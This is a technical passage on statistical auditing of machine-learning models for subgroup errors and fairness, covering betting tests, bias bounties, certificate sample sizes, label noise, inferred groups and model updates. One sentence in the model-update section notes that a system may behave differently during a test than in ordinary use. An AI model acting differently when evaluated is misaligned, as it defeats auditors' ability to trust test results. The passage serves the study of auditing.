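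Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set δ to 0.1. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. When they shuffled the reports and ran the test without the correction for 29 groups, the first flag came only slightly sooner.

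The auditor can raise β and test the same reports again, for the same reason that an auditor can repeat a test with different targets. With β = 3, the test flagged the men after 80 reports, so the auditor could then say with 90% confidence that their share of the reports was at least three times their share of the vaccinated population. The researchers estimated that population share by multiplying separate figures for age and sex, because no combined figures were available.

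A group can also be over-represented because its members report more readily. If they file at most b times as many reports per harm as the average person, their risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, for example, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average. However many reports there are, b cannot be determined from them alone, so this lower bound depends on an assumption about b.

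Dai and colleagues studied this problem using data on 183,000 people whom lenders had refused a mortgage, divided into 115 groups. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income, and they simulated several reporting patterns. When financially healthier applicants were more likely to report, the betting test with β = 1.2 issued its first flag after 638 reports on average, and the flagged groups had 1.70 times the average rate of harm. With β = 1.8, the first flag took more than 16,000 reports on average.

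When financially weaker applicants were more likely to report, the flags could be misleading. At β = 1.6, a faster test, valid only in large samples, flagged groups with just 1.05 times the average rate of harm. The betting test flagged groups with 1.71 times the average rate on the same pattern, but it too guarantees only that a flagged group is over-represented among the reports.

### Active querying for named groups

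Other adaptive methods are designed to measure a particular disparity with as few queries to the model as possible. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimate the difference in AUC between two named groups. They train two small surrogate models to reproduce the scores the audited model has given so far, while making the AUC difference as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other. They then query the audited model on the cases where the surrogates disagree most.

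On a hate-speech classifier, this method came within 0.02 of the true difference after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced by group. On GPT-4.1-mini, which scored short biographies by occupation, the averages were 340 and 1,748 queries. The researchers could tell when the estimate was close enough because they knew the true difference, but an auditor would not know it. The method reduces the number of queries but not the labeling required, since it assumes that the auditor already has the correct labels.

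The two surrogates give an interval for the difference, but it is not a confidence interval. Hartmann and colleagues write that when the surrogate and the audited model have different designs, the interval is "an operational proxy rather than a coverage guarantee". It also does not bound the model's error in the worst subgroup.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, prove a guarantee about how well an auditor can predict differences in a model's decisions between groups, rather than about the model's error in a subgroup. Each query contains one person from every protected group, and the model's owner reveals only how the decisions differ. The auditor keeps a set of candidate rules that predict these differences and fit all the answers so far, and queries only where the candidates disagree. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final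 rule is wrong on at most a share ε of all queries with one person per group. The auditor then uses the rule to estimate the largest gap in positive decisions between any two groups.

The guarantee requires the true rule to be among the initial candidates. Even then, it covers only the rates of positive decisions in the groups that the auditor named. A model could have equal rates in every group and still make most of its errors in one of them.

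### Reusing a held-out set

Betting on new cases avoids a problem with having many people test subgroups on the same held-out set. The proof for sample splitting requires the subgroup to be independent of the test cases. The first subgroup submitted meets this requirement, but later ones may not, because people can choose them using earlier results, which depend on the test cases.

Suppose a checker reports the number of errors in any submitted subgroup. A participant submits "women", and then "women, except those born on 3 May 1961". If the count drops by one, the model erred on a woman born that day. The participant could repeat this with many narrow rules and build a subgroup in which every held-out case is an error. Its exact lower bound would be close to 100%, even if its true error rate were 10%. Participants can also overfit by accident if they keep refining whichever subgroups score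 badly.

The checker needs a smaller correction if it reveals less. Suppose it answers only "flagged" or "not flagged" and stops after the first flag. Every answer before each submission must then have been "not flagged", so any given strategy's submissions are predictable. A limit of 100 submissions therefore requires the same correction as a fixed list of 100 subgroups. If the checker continues until the second flag, the participant's choices can also depend on when the first one came. The strategy could then submit any of up to 5,050 subgroups, and the checker must correct for all of them. Allowing more flags multiplies this number further, and reporting exact counts would multiply it far more.

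Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, use this counting argument to run a public competition on one held-out set. Bias bounties are modelled on the rewards software companies pay for finding security flaws. A participant submits a subgroup together with a new model that does better on it than the current model. Requiring a better model excludes subgroups that are hard for any model, such as photographs in which something covers the face.

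The checker multiplies the subgroup's share of the held-out set by the reduction in its error rate. It accepts the submission if the product is at least three-quarters of a chosen value ε, and reports only its decision to the participant. With high probability, every accepted submission has a true product of at least ε/2, and every rejected one has a true product below ε. After accepting a submission, the organiser uses the new model for that subgroup and the old one for everyone else. Each acceptance reduces the overall error by at least ε/2, so at most 2/ε submissions can be accepted, which limits the number of possible histories of acceptances and rejections.

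The number of held-out cases required is

n ≥ 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the maximum number of submissions. Because U appears only inside the logarithm, raising it from 1,000 to a million requires just 65% more data. But the starting point is high. With ε and δ both at 0.05, even 1,000 submissions require about 5.5 million held-out cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention that adding noise to the answers could reduce the number somewhat.

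An accepted submission also gives a lower bound on the old model's error in the subgroup, since an error rate can't fall by more than its starting value. If the true product is at least ε/2, the old model's error rate in the subgroup was at least ε/2 divided by the subgroup's mass. With ε = 0.05 and a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, that error rate was at least 25%.

This rule serves small subgroups badly, as does the mass-weighted metric of Kearns and colleagues. At ε = 0.05, the checker rejects every subgroup that makes up less than 3.75% of the held-out set, even if the old model was always wrong on it and the new one is always right. Organisers can lower ε to protect smaller groups, but halving it requires eight times as many held-out cases.

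## What it takes to rule out a bad subgroup

Suppose one subgroup on a list of 200 has 6 errors in 50 cases. With the Bonferroni correction, the exact bounds are L(G) = 2% and U(G) = 35%, so the true rate could be anywhere in between. The lower bound justifies a flag at a tolerance of 1% but not 5%, and the upper bound justifies a certificate at a tolerance of 40% but not 20%.

A lower bound of 2% doesn't show that the subgroup is safe, though someone who sees only "at least 2%" may read it that way. Another subgroup, with 230 errors in 10,000 cases, has the same lower bound but an upper bound of 3%. Only the second subgroup has good evidence of a low error rate, and that evidence comes from the upper bound.

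### What an audit without flags could have missed

An audit can flag nothing for at least three reasons, according to *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026): there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The printed results look the same in all three cases. In tests on simulated patients, the paper's tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases. Given the wrong list of proxy attributes, it recovered the cause in none of 48 cases and gave no warning.

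An auditor can check whether a subgroup is too small by computing the power before the audit:

1. Find the smallest number of errors, c, for which L(G) would exceed the tolerance.
2. Choose a true error rate e that the audit ought to detect.
3. Compute the binomial probability of c or more errors among n_G cases at rate e.

In the earlier example, with a tolerance of 10% and a list of 200 subgroups, the audit flags a subgroup of 40 cases only if it has at least 13 errors. If the subgroup's true error rate is 30%, the audit misses it 58% of the time.

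The minimum detectable error is the lowest true error rate that the audit would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. To find it, the auditor repeats step 3 at rising values of e until the power reaches 80%. For the same tolerance and list:

| Cases in subgroup | Errors needed for a flag | Minimum detectable error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 | 38% |
| 100 | 23 | 26% |
| 400 | 63 | 17% |
| 1,600 | 204 | 13% |

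An auditor who wants to detect error rates of 20% therefore needs about 220 cases in each subgroup. The audit could not flag a subgroup of three or fewer cases even if the model erred on all of them. Ferrara and colleagues compute similar limits for their own test.

The number of people who count toward an error estimate can be much smaller than the subgroup. If the audit measures how often a model misses a disease, only the members who have the disease count, as Roy and colleagues point out for a related measure. In a subgroup of 400 where a tenth have the disease, only 40 people count, so the minimum detectable error for missed cases is 38%, not 17%.

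This figure is for planning. After the data are collected, U(G) is more informative because it uses the model's observed errors. A subgroup with no errors in 40 cases has a corrected upper bound of 19%, even though the minimum detectable error was 38%.

### The price of a certificate

To certify a subgroup, an auditor has to collect enough cases to make a higher error rate implausible. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be (1 − p)^n. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the rate is at most t, an auditor who sees no errors needs

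(1 − t)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − t)

For a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, this gives 58.4, so one subgroup needs 59 cases without an error. For a list of 200 subgroups, the Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.00025, and each subgroup needs 162 error-free cases. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population, the auditor must draw 162/0.01 = 16,200 random cases on average to find 162 members. To be 95% sure of finding that many, the auditor must draw about 18,400.

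Halving the tolerated error rate roughly doubles the number of cases needed. With no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies to software. Showing that a program fails at most once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a 0.1% limit on critical errors in reading financial documents requires 2,995 error-free cases.

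Flagging a bad subgroup can take far less data than ruling one out. For a single subgroup named in advance, three errors in ten cases are enough to flag it at a tolerance of 5%.

All these certificate sizes assume that the model makes no errors. For a single subgroup at a tolerance of 5%, one error raises the requirement from 59 cases to 93, and two raise it to 124. An auditor who plans for zero errors will also reject many good models. A model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 20% chance of making no errors in 162 cases.

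deVadoss therefore calculates how many cases would give an acceptable subgroup an 80% chance of passing. With a tolerance of 5%, a true error rate of 2% and 97.5% confidence, the answer is 312. If the auditor samples the whole population at random, the total is at least 312 divided by the subgroup's mass:

| Subgroup's share of population | Total cases required |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,560 |
| 10% | 3,120 |
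| 5% | 6,240 |
| 1% | 31,200 |

The study is synthetic, but the relationship between a subgroup's mass and the number of random cases needed follows from the arithmetic of random sampling. For a family of subgroups, the smallest mass determines how many are needed, and correcting for the number of subgroups raises that total further. At 95% confidence across 200 subgroups, the 312 cases needed within a subgroup become about 750, so a subgroup with 1% of the population requires about 75,000 random cases. Even then, if all 200 subgroups had a true error rate of 2%, about 40 of them would fail to get a certificate.

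An audit of the whole population can easily miss a high error rate in a small subgroup. deVadoss considers a subgroup with 1% of the population and an error rate of 15%, while everyone else has an error rate of 2%. An audit of 400 cases has an 85% chance of certifying the model overall, and an audit of 1,600 cases almost always certifies it. He concludes that such an audit is no evidence about the subgroup. That is right for very small subgroups, but if the overall error rate is at most 5%, the error rate in a subgroup with a fifth of the population is at most 25%.

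Real datasets often have too few cases to meet these requirements. Li and Yu looked for systems that make harmful recommendations in at most 1% of severe cases. For chest X-rays, they had 366 severe cases but needed 1,233 without an error after correcting for many candidate systems. Even with a single candidate, they would have needed 459. On retinal images, their selected system made no errors in 65 severe cases, but the upper bound on its error rate in such cases was still 13.2%.

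The adaptive methods of the previous section can find a fault quickly, but they cannot greatly reduce the number of checks a certificate requires. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) considers a filter that discards items and an auditor who wants to show that it wrongly discarded fewer than M out of N. A simple audit checks about (N/M) × ln(1/δ) random items and passes the filter if none was wrongly discarded. The paper proves that when the filter has made no mistakes, no valid audit can reduce this number by more than a constant factor, even if it chooses each item based on earlier results. Adapting doesn't help much here because finding no mistakes so far gives the auditor little indication of where any might be.

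### Sampling each subgroup separately

Much of the labelling effort goes to people outside the subgroup. If records already show who belongs to it, the auditor can draw members at random and label only them. This stratified sampling reduces the number of labelled cases in the earlier example from 16,200 to 162. The exact bound remains valid because it requires only a random sample of the subgroup.

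In *ProxyGuard*, Mahato and Dhungana (2026) compared the two designs in a preregistered simulation. Their method checks whether a model trained on a substitute dataset, such as synthetic records, meets fixed limits on the real population. The subgroup made up 2% of the population, and the tolerance was 10%. They ran 5,000 simulated audits of six candidates, each with a true error rate of 4% in the subgroup. Power is the average share of these acceptable candidates that the audit certified.

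| Labelled cases | Subgroup members, random sample | Power | Subgroup members, stratified sample | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0% | 250 | 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0% | 500 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 9.0% | 1,000 | 100% |

Candidate subgroups with 20 members could not be certified. If the model's true error rate in such a subgroup were 10%, it would make no errors on the 20 cases 12% of the time, which is too often for a 95% guarantee. When the true error rate was exactly 10%, the stratified audits wrongly certified at least one of the six candidates in 2.9% to 4.9% of runs, within the permitted 5%.

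Stratification reduces the amount of labelling but not necessarily the work of finding people. Mahato and Dhungana note that finding 500 members of this subgroup could mean screening about 25,000 records. Screening takes little work if a database lists the relevant attribute, but much more if somebody has to ask each person.

How many cases stratified sampling saves also depends on how unequal the subgroups are in size. If 200 separate subgroups each make up 0.5% of the population, a stratified sample with 162 members of each has 32,400 cases, and a random sample of that size also contains 162 members of each subgroup on average. But if one subgroup makes up only 0.05%, a random sample needs 324,000 cases to contain 162 of its members on average, while a stratified sample still needs 32,400.

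Overlapping subgroups require more care. If the auditor deliberately includes extra women under 25, the women in the sample are no longer a random sample of women. The auditor then has to weight each age group by its true share among women and use a bound for weighted averages. Mahato and Dhungana give one based on Hoeffding's inequality.

Small subgroups are a problem even when they aren't demographic groups. In the voice-assistant data described earlier, Basu tried to guarantee separately for each of eight user intents, such as asking about the weather or setting a reminder, that the error rate was at most 10%, with 90% confidence. Only calendar requests, with 167 cases, qualified. The assistant could answer 61% of them with stored responses, and the error rate on test data was 0.6%. The other seven intents had between 32 and 78 cases each, and Basu estimates that each would need about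 120.

That estimate is specific to Hoeffding's inequality. With the exact bound, 22 cases without an error would be enough, so some of the seven might have qualified for at least their most confident answers. On a second dataset with 20 intents, none qualified. The largest intent had 16 cases, too few even for the exact bound. For assistants with 10 to 20 intents, Basu recommends giving an overall guarantee and monitoring each intent separately without one.

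### What a complete search adds

A heuristic search that finds nothing worse than 8% does not cap the worst-case error, because it may have overlooked a worse subgroup.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, show how a complete search can give an upper bound over billions of subgroups. They compare two populations, such as people who earn more than $50,000 and people who earn less. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest difference between any subgroup's shares of the two populations. For example, if Black women make up 3% of one population and 8% of the other, the maximum is at least 5 percentage points.

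With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 3^d possible subgroups. If N is the size of the smaller of the two samples, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

true maximum ≤ observed maximum + 4√((2d + ln(2/δ)) / (2N))

The necessary sample size depends on the number of subgroups only through its logarithm, so it grows in proportion to d, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially. An attribute with ten categories counts as ten yes-or-no attributes. For ten yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 people in each sample, the margin at 95% confidence is 14 percentage points. This is much wider than necessary, since applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound directly to the 59,049 subgroups gives a margin of 5.5 points.

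The inequality gives an upper bound only if the observed maximum is the real maximum in the sample. Němeček and colleagues find it with mixed-integer optimisation, which can rule out large sets of combinations without checking each one. They tested ten comparisons from US census data, with up to 14 protected attributes and more than 5 billion possible subgroups. In nearly every run, the solver found the maximum and proved it optimal within 10 minutes. The 13 exceptions were on datasets with many attributes and many people. A solver that runs out of time can still report a ceiling on the maximum, which the auditor can use instead.

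The discrepancy is a difference in shares, not an error rate. To apply it to errors, an auditor can compare the cases that the model got wrong with those that it got right. Let ē be the overall error rate, and let D be the subgroup's share of the wrong cases minus its share of the right ones. Then

e(G) = ē + ē(1 − ē) × D / (mass of G)

If the overall error rate is 5% and D is at most 10 percentage points for every subgroup, the error rate is at most 9.8% in a subgroup with a tenth of the population. In a subgroup with a hundredth of the population, it could be as high as 52.5%, so a small discrepancy does not rule out a high error rate in a small subgroup.

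The smaller sample now consists of the errors, which are few if the model is good. With ten attributes and 400 errors among 8,000 cases, the theorem's margin for D is 70 percentage points, and the direct calculation gives 17. A complete search removes the risk of overlooking a subgroup, but the margin remains wide when there are few errors.

### Flagging, certifying or making no claim

The bound an auditor needs depends on the decision. A regulator that wants to fine a company or withdraw a product needs a lower bound above the tolerance, because it has to show that at least one subgroup's error is too high. Developers looking for faults to fix also need lower bounds, though they can accept more false alarms. A body that approves a model for use needs upper bounds below the tolerance for every subgroup it promises to protect.

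An auditor who wants to report both certificates and violations has to limit the errors in each. Mahato and Dhungana give each its own error budget and report everything else as unresolved. If each budget is 5%, the certificates and violations are all correct with probability at least 90%.

The subgroup with 6 errors in 50 cases is unresolved at a tolerance of 10%, because the interval for its error rate runs from 2% to 35%. Whether the model stays in use for this subgroup therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. It stays in use if critics have to prove harm, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

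There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer before approval, because the developer usually has better access to data and can decide how much to collect. Sparse data would then delay approval, rather than let a model through because critics can't prove it is bad. The main objection is that small groups may have to wait longest for useful tools. A model with a 4% error rate could be much better for them than what they have now, even if proving it would take years. An approving body should therefore also consider how often the existing alternative fails.

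After approval, a regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence before withdrawing a model that people rely on. But if withdrawal requires a flag, the regulator should make sure the audit has enough power to raise one.

The auditor can also certify some subgroups and make no claim about others. Li and Yu did this for images of skin lesions, with an error limit of 5%. They certified their system for melanoma, where 302 cases gave an upper bound of 4.9%. They did not certify it for squamous-cell carcinoma, which had no errors in 42 cases, because the same correction would have required 199 cases. They prove that withholding one claim leaves the other certificates valid, because the simultaneous guarantee already covers every claim they might have made. However, the remaining certificates do not limit the worst-case error over the full list, so the auditor should name the subgroups left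 out.

Withholding a claim about a subgroup protects its members only if their cases are then handled differently. A hospital could send patients over 80 to a doctor if the model has no certificate for them, but it could not do the same for patients with squamous-cell carcinoma, because it does not know who they are until they are diagnosed. For a subgroup like this, the hospital has to collect more cases, add a safeguard for everyone, or accept a risk that it cannot show is below its limit.

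Collecting more data and testing again creates another opportunity for error. deVadoss simulated systems going through 24 rounds of certification, where 30% of the versions submitted had a failure rate exactly at the tolerance and the rest were acceptable. When every round used the same permitted failure probability, the auditor wrongly certified at least one version in 23% of the simulations. Halving that probability each round reduced the figure to 1%, but it also reduced the share of acceptable versions that were certified from 94% to 21%. An approving body therefore has to decide in advance how many attempts a developer gets and how to divide δ among them.

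## When a valid bound does not describe the deployed system

A lower confidence bound applies to the population the auditor sampled, the recorded labels and groups, and the version of the model the auditor tested. An auditor who fixes the family of subgroups beforehand and never reuses held-out data can still get a bound that is wrong for the deployed system.

| Assumption | What happens to the lower bound if it fails |
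|---|---|
| The sample represents the people served | Too high or too low, depending on whom the sample over-represents |
| The labels are correct | Usually too high for an accurate model, if labels are wrong at random |
| The recorded groups are the real ones | Usually too low for a subgroup that fares worse than others |
| The cases are independent | Exceeds the true error more often than δ allows |
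| The model has not changed | Too high or too low |

Collecting more cases in the same way repairs none of these failures.

### Who is in the sample

Suppose a hospital audits only the cases that a doctor sent for review. Doctors are more likely to query a wrong prediction than a right one, so the sample contains too many errors. If the members of G on whom the model errs are r times as likely to enter the sample as the other members, the bound on the true error rate becomes

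L(G) / (L(G) + r × (1 − L(G)))

For the subgroup with 30 errors in 200 cases, L(G) is 11%. If errors are twice as likely as correct predictions to enter the sample (r = 2), the lower bound on the deployed system's error rate drops to 5.8%. If errors are half as likely to enter, it rises to 19.8%, so the original bound is still valid but lower than necessary. The auditor can't estimate r from the audit sample and has to judge it from how the hospital collected the cases.

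Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which kinds of selection distort an evaluation most. When selection depends only on a person's inputs or group, the relationship between those and the outcome is the same in the sample as in the population. The best possible predictor for the sample is then also the best for the population, although its average error may differ because the mix of people differs. An auditor who knows the population's mix can correct for this by reweighting the cases.

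Selection that depends on both the outcome and the group is worse. In one of their simulations, the data included 80% of people without the outcome, but only 50% of people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. By Bayes' rule, a model that fits these data perfectly will predict a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second for someone whose true risk is 50%. An audit sample collected in the same way would not reveal these errors, because the predictions would match the outcomes in that sample.

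### Unequal error without unequal treatment

Even with a representative sample, a high error rate in one subgroup does not show that the model treats that subgroup unfairly. Suppose a disease affects 40% of patients with a certain symptom and 10% of those without it, whatever group they belong to. If the model's only input is the symptom, it makes the fewest errors by predicting "healthy" for everyone. Its error rate is then 25% in a group where half the patients have the symptom, and 13% in a group where a tenth have it. A lower bound of 20% for the first group would be correct, but no model with the same input could have an error rate below 25% in that group.

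Pfohl and colleagues examine six ways in which groups can differ, and the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of them. They therefore suggest that the auditor weight everyone in the population by the probability that a person with the same inputs belongs to the subgroup, then compare the weighted error rate with the subgroup's own. In the example, both rates are 25%, so the symptom explains the whole gap.

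One test of this used Californian census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The inputs explained much of the difference in performance between each group and the population for a model that predicted income, but generally not for a model that predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

A gap in error rates can still be a problem when differences in the groups' inputs explain it. If the model in the example predicted "ill" for everyone with the symptom, the first group's error rate would rise to 35%. The weighted comparison would again find no difference, because the model makes the same avoidable mistakes in both groups. The inputs may also differ because of unequal living conditions, which Pfohl and colleagues give as a reason health data differ by race. The comparison helps find the cause of a high error rate, but patients face that error rate whatever the cause.

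### Wrong labels

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question incorrectly for 2% of a subgroup, and 5% of the audit labels are wrong at random. In 1,000 cases from that subgroup, the model makes 20 errors on average.

- Of the 980 correct predictions, 49 have a wrong label and look like errors.
- Of the 20 real errors, one has a wrong label that agrees with the model, so it looks correct.

The auditor therefore counts 49 + 19 = 68 errors. The exact 95% lower bound is 5.5%, nearly three times the true error rate, and at a tolerance of 5% the auditor would flag the subgroup. In general, if a share λ of the labels is wrong at random, the apparent error rate is

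e(G) × (1 − λ) + (1 − e(G)) × λ

which is 6.8% here. A larger sample would make matters worse, because the bound would rise towards 6.8%.

If the auditor knows λ, solving this formula for e(G) lowers the bound from 5.5% to 0.6%. If the label errors may not be random, the auditor can instead subtract λ from the original bound, which gives 0.5%. Subtracting λ is valid wherever the wrong labels fall, because each one adds at most one apparent error.

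A better remedy is to have an expert recheck the 68 apparent errors. If the expert confirms 19, the lower bound is 1.2%. The auditor does not need to recheck the other 932 cases, since any errors among them would only raise the count. An upper bound would require checking those cases too.

Label errors are harder to notice when the model shares them. If doctors often missed a disease in women, a model trained on their records may learn to miss it too, and those mistakes will then count as correct in the audit. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this from the recorded data without knowing how the bias arose. The lower bound remains valid but is too low, whereas an upper bound can fail. With 5% of labels wrong, an upper bound of 5% on the measured error rate guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 10%.

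### Missing and inferred groups

Auditors who infer group membership from names or addresses will assign some people to the wrong group. Suppose a model errs on 30% of a subgroup and 10% of everyone else, and 30% of the people the auditor assigns to the subgroup do not belong to it. If assignment mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the error rate in the inferred group is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%. An auditor who tolerates error rates up to 25% would probably miss the problem.

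*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* reports this effect in audits of advert delivery on social-media platforms. Uncorrected inference errors led auditors to miss real differences between groups, and adjusting for the expected errors made the audits more sensitive. The bias can also go the other way, for example when a model does badly in certain neighbourhoods and the auditor infers race from addresses. The model may then do worse on the inferred group than on the real one.

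More data cannot settle the direction. Suppose half the residents of a neighbourhood belong to a group and the model errs on 10% of all residents. The group's error rate is 20% if every error falls on members and zero if none does. Kallus and colleagues prove a general version for disparities between groups. Whenever the proxies leave both membership and the model's results uncertain for some people, at least two populations with different disparities fit the data equally well.

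*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examines how missing group labels affect a different kind of audit, which recommends one of several methods for making a model fairer. The experiments used four prediction tasks from US census data, with groups defined by race, sex and both together. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%, partly because each rerun also drew different rows of data.

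Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used the full set to measure their results. The experiments therefore did not mix subgroups in the way described above, and they do not show that missing labels do little harm to an audit. They do show that the worst subgroup can be unstable. Even with complete labels, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed 58.4% of the time between runs that differed only in their seed.

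Tomar proposes that every such audit report nine things:

- the methods it compared
- the rule for choosing among them
- any methods that gave identical predictions
- how much the results change when the auditor reruns the audit with complete labels
- how many labels were available and how many people had unknown membership
- why labels were missing, and for whom
- gaps between intersectional groups, such as Black women
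- the accuracy in the worst-off group, next to overall accuracy
- which group that is, and how often it changes between runs

The first four concern the choice of method, but the other five would be just as useful alongside a lower bound. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software to report the number of people in unknown categories. Its rules also let auditors exclude categories with less than 2% of the data, according to Tomar, so a report could omit the smallest groups.

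### Repeated records from one person

If a model misreads one X-ray of a patient, it will probably misread the next one too. Suppose each patient contributes c records, and the correlation between errors on two records of the same patient is ρ. The variance of the observed error rate is then 1 + (c − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases, so the effective sample size is

n_G / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

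Suppose the subgroup with 30 errors in 200 cases consists of 40 patients with five X-rays each. If errors on the same patient's X-rays have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 X-rays carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The lower bound for 10 errors in 67 is 8.3%, compared with 11% for 30 in 200. If the model is always right or always wrong about a patient, the data amount to errors on 6 of 40 patients, and the bound is 6.7%. Treating the X-rays as independent makes the interval too narrow at both ends, so false flags and false certificates both become more common.

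The simplest remedy is to pick one record per patient at random and compute the exact bound from those records. An auditor who wants to use all the records can instead use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related records, such as all of one patient's visits.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, the audit of Alzheimer's forecasts described in the first section, uses this kind of resampling. It covers 400 people from one study and 658 from another. Its sample sizes count visits, so one person can appear several times. Two models use only a person's first visit to forecast up to 26 biomarkers and test scores at 12, 24 and 48 months. A forecast counts as a success only if its prediction band contains every value measured at the later visit. The researchers kept all of a person's visits in the same part of the data. They chose the highest-risk subgroup for eight of the nine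 attributes before looking at its coverage, and for sex they chose men by convention.

The paper compares a band calibrated on everyone with bands calibrated separately for each subgroup. At least one of these standard methods fell more than a point short of its target in 57 of 68 combinations of study, attribute, model and target. The abstract attributes all 57 shortfalls to the band calibrated on everyone, but in the paper's breakdown that band fell short for 44% of high-risk subgroups and the separate bands fell short for 71%.

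The separate bands did worst in small subgroups. With a target of 95% in the first study, they had these results:

| Subgroup | Test visits | Observed coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 58% | 51% to 78% |
| Low score on a memory and thinking test | 45 | 67% | 54% to 84% |
| More severe dementia rating | 40 | 72% | 60% to 84% |

The matching lower bounds on the miss rate are 22% for the first subgroup and 16% for the other two, compared with a target of at most 5%. These are the three lowest of nine results, so the winner's curse applies, but the shortfalls are large.

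A band calibrated on fewer than 19 patients cannot reach 95% coverage unless it is infinitely wide, which explains much of the failure. The single band used for everyone was too narrow for patients whose disease was hard to predict. Its coverage fell an average of 6.1 percentage points below the target in subgroups defined by genetic risk or severity. Demographic subgroups had no average shortfall, but coverage was about 5 points too low among people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low among those with little education. Pooling calibration data across folds and then calibrating by subgroup brought nearly every high-risk subgroup back to its target.

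### Updates to the model

A bound holds for the version the auditor tested. A newer version's error rate can differ only if the two versions answer some cases differently. If they disagree on at most a share d of the subgroup, the new version's error rate is at least L(G) − d. For example, if the lower bound is 11% and the versions disagree on at most 3% of cases, the new version's error rate is at least 8%. The auditor can measure disagreement without correct labels by comparing both versions' answers to the same cases. If d is an upper confidence bound, the auditor has to divide δ between the two bounds.

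Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask which updates would preserve an audited property. The model's owner tells the auditor what class of models the update may come from, and the auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions. In a weak audit, the auditor must find one model in the class with the same property, and in a strong audit, all of them. Their main results concern the gap in positive decisions between two groups.

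For a finite class of models, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models. For an infinite class, it depends on a quantity related to the VC dimension and never larger than it. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of audit is possible. In experiments that replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest, the estimate of the gap from 1,000 labelled cases was off by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on student records. Both errors exceed the paper's tolerance of 0.5 points.

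An update that preserves this gap can still raise the error rate. Ajarra and Basu outline an extension to prediction error, but only for the overall rate. For a particular subgroup, the auditor should measure the disagreement or repeat the test.

A system may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, so its test results may not apply after deployment, even if nobody updates it.

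### Bounds from population statistics

Sometimes an auditor has no individual cases. For example, an insurer might publish how many people in each state it classifies as at risk of diabetes, while the government publishes how many have the disease. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) shows how to derive a lower bound on a model's inaccuracy and unfairness from such figures alone.

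Their simplest example has two regions of equal size:

| Region | Truly positive | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% |
| Right | 70% | 70% |

In the left region, the model labels 50% of people positive when only 30% are, so it must be wrong about at least 20% of the people there. In the right region, it could make no errors. The overall error rate is therefore at least 10%, and the left region is a witness subgroup with an error rate of at least 20%.

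This bound has no δ and is certain to hold if the published figures are exact. But the left region's error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, because the figures don't show whether the people labelled positive are the ones who have the condition. This uncertainty comes from missing information, like the range of disparities in Kallus and colleagues, so the bound would stay at 20% however many people the figures covered. A confidence bound instead accounts for chance in drawing a sample, and it approaches the true rate as the sample grows.

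To narrow the range, the auditor needs another fact. Suppose the model is known to be fair in the sense that its false positive rate, a, and its false negative rate, b, are the same in both regions. Then

- 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.5 in the left region
- 0.3a + 0.7(1 − b) = 0.7 in the right region

The only solution is a = 35% and b = 15%, which gives an overall error rate of exactly 25%. The model errs on 29% of people in the left region and 21% in the right, so error is again unequal despite equal treatment.

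For models that may be unfair, Sabato and Yom-Tov define unfairness as the smallest share of the population whom the model must treat differently from a common baseline. In the example, an error rate of 10% implies an unfairness of 10%, and an unfairness of zero implies an error rate of 25%. They combine the two in a measure called discrepancy:

β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error

The auditor chooses β according to how much each kind of harm matters. An algorithm then finds the lowest discrepancy consistent with the published figures.

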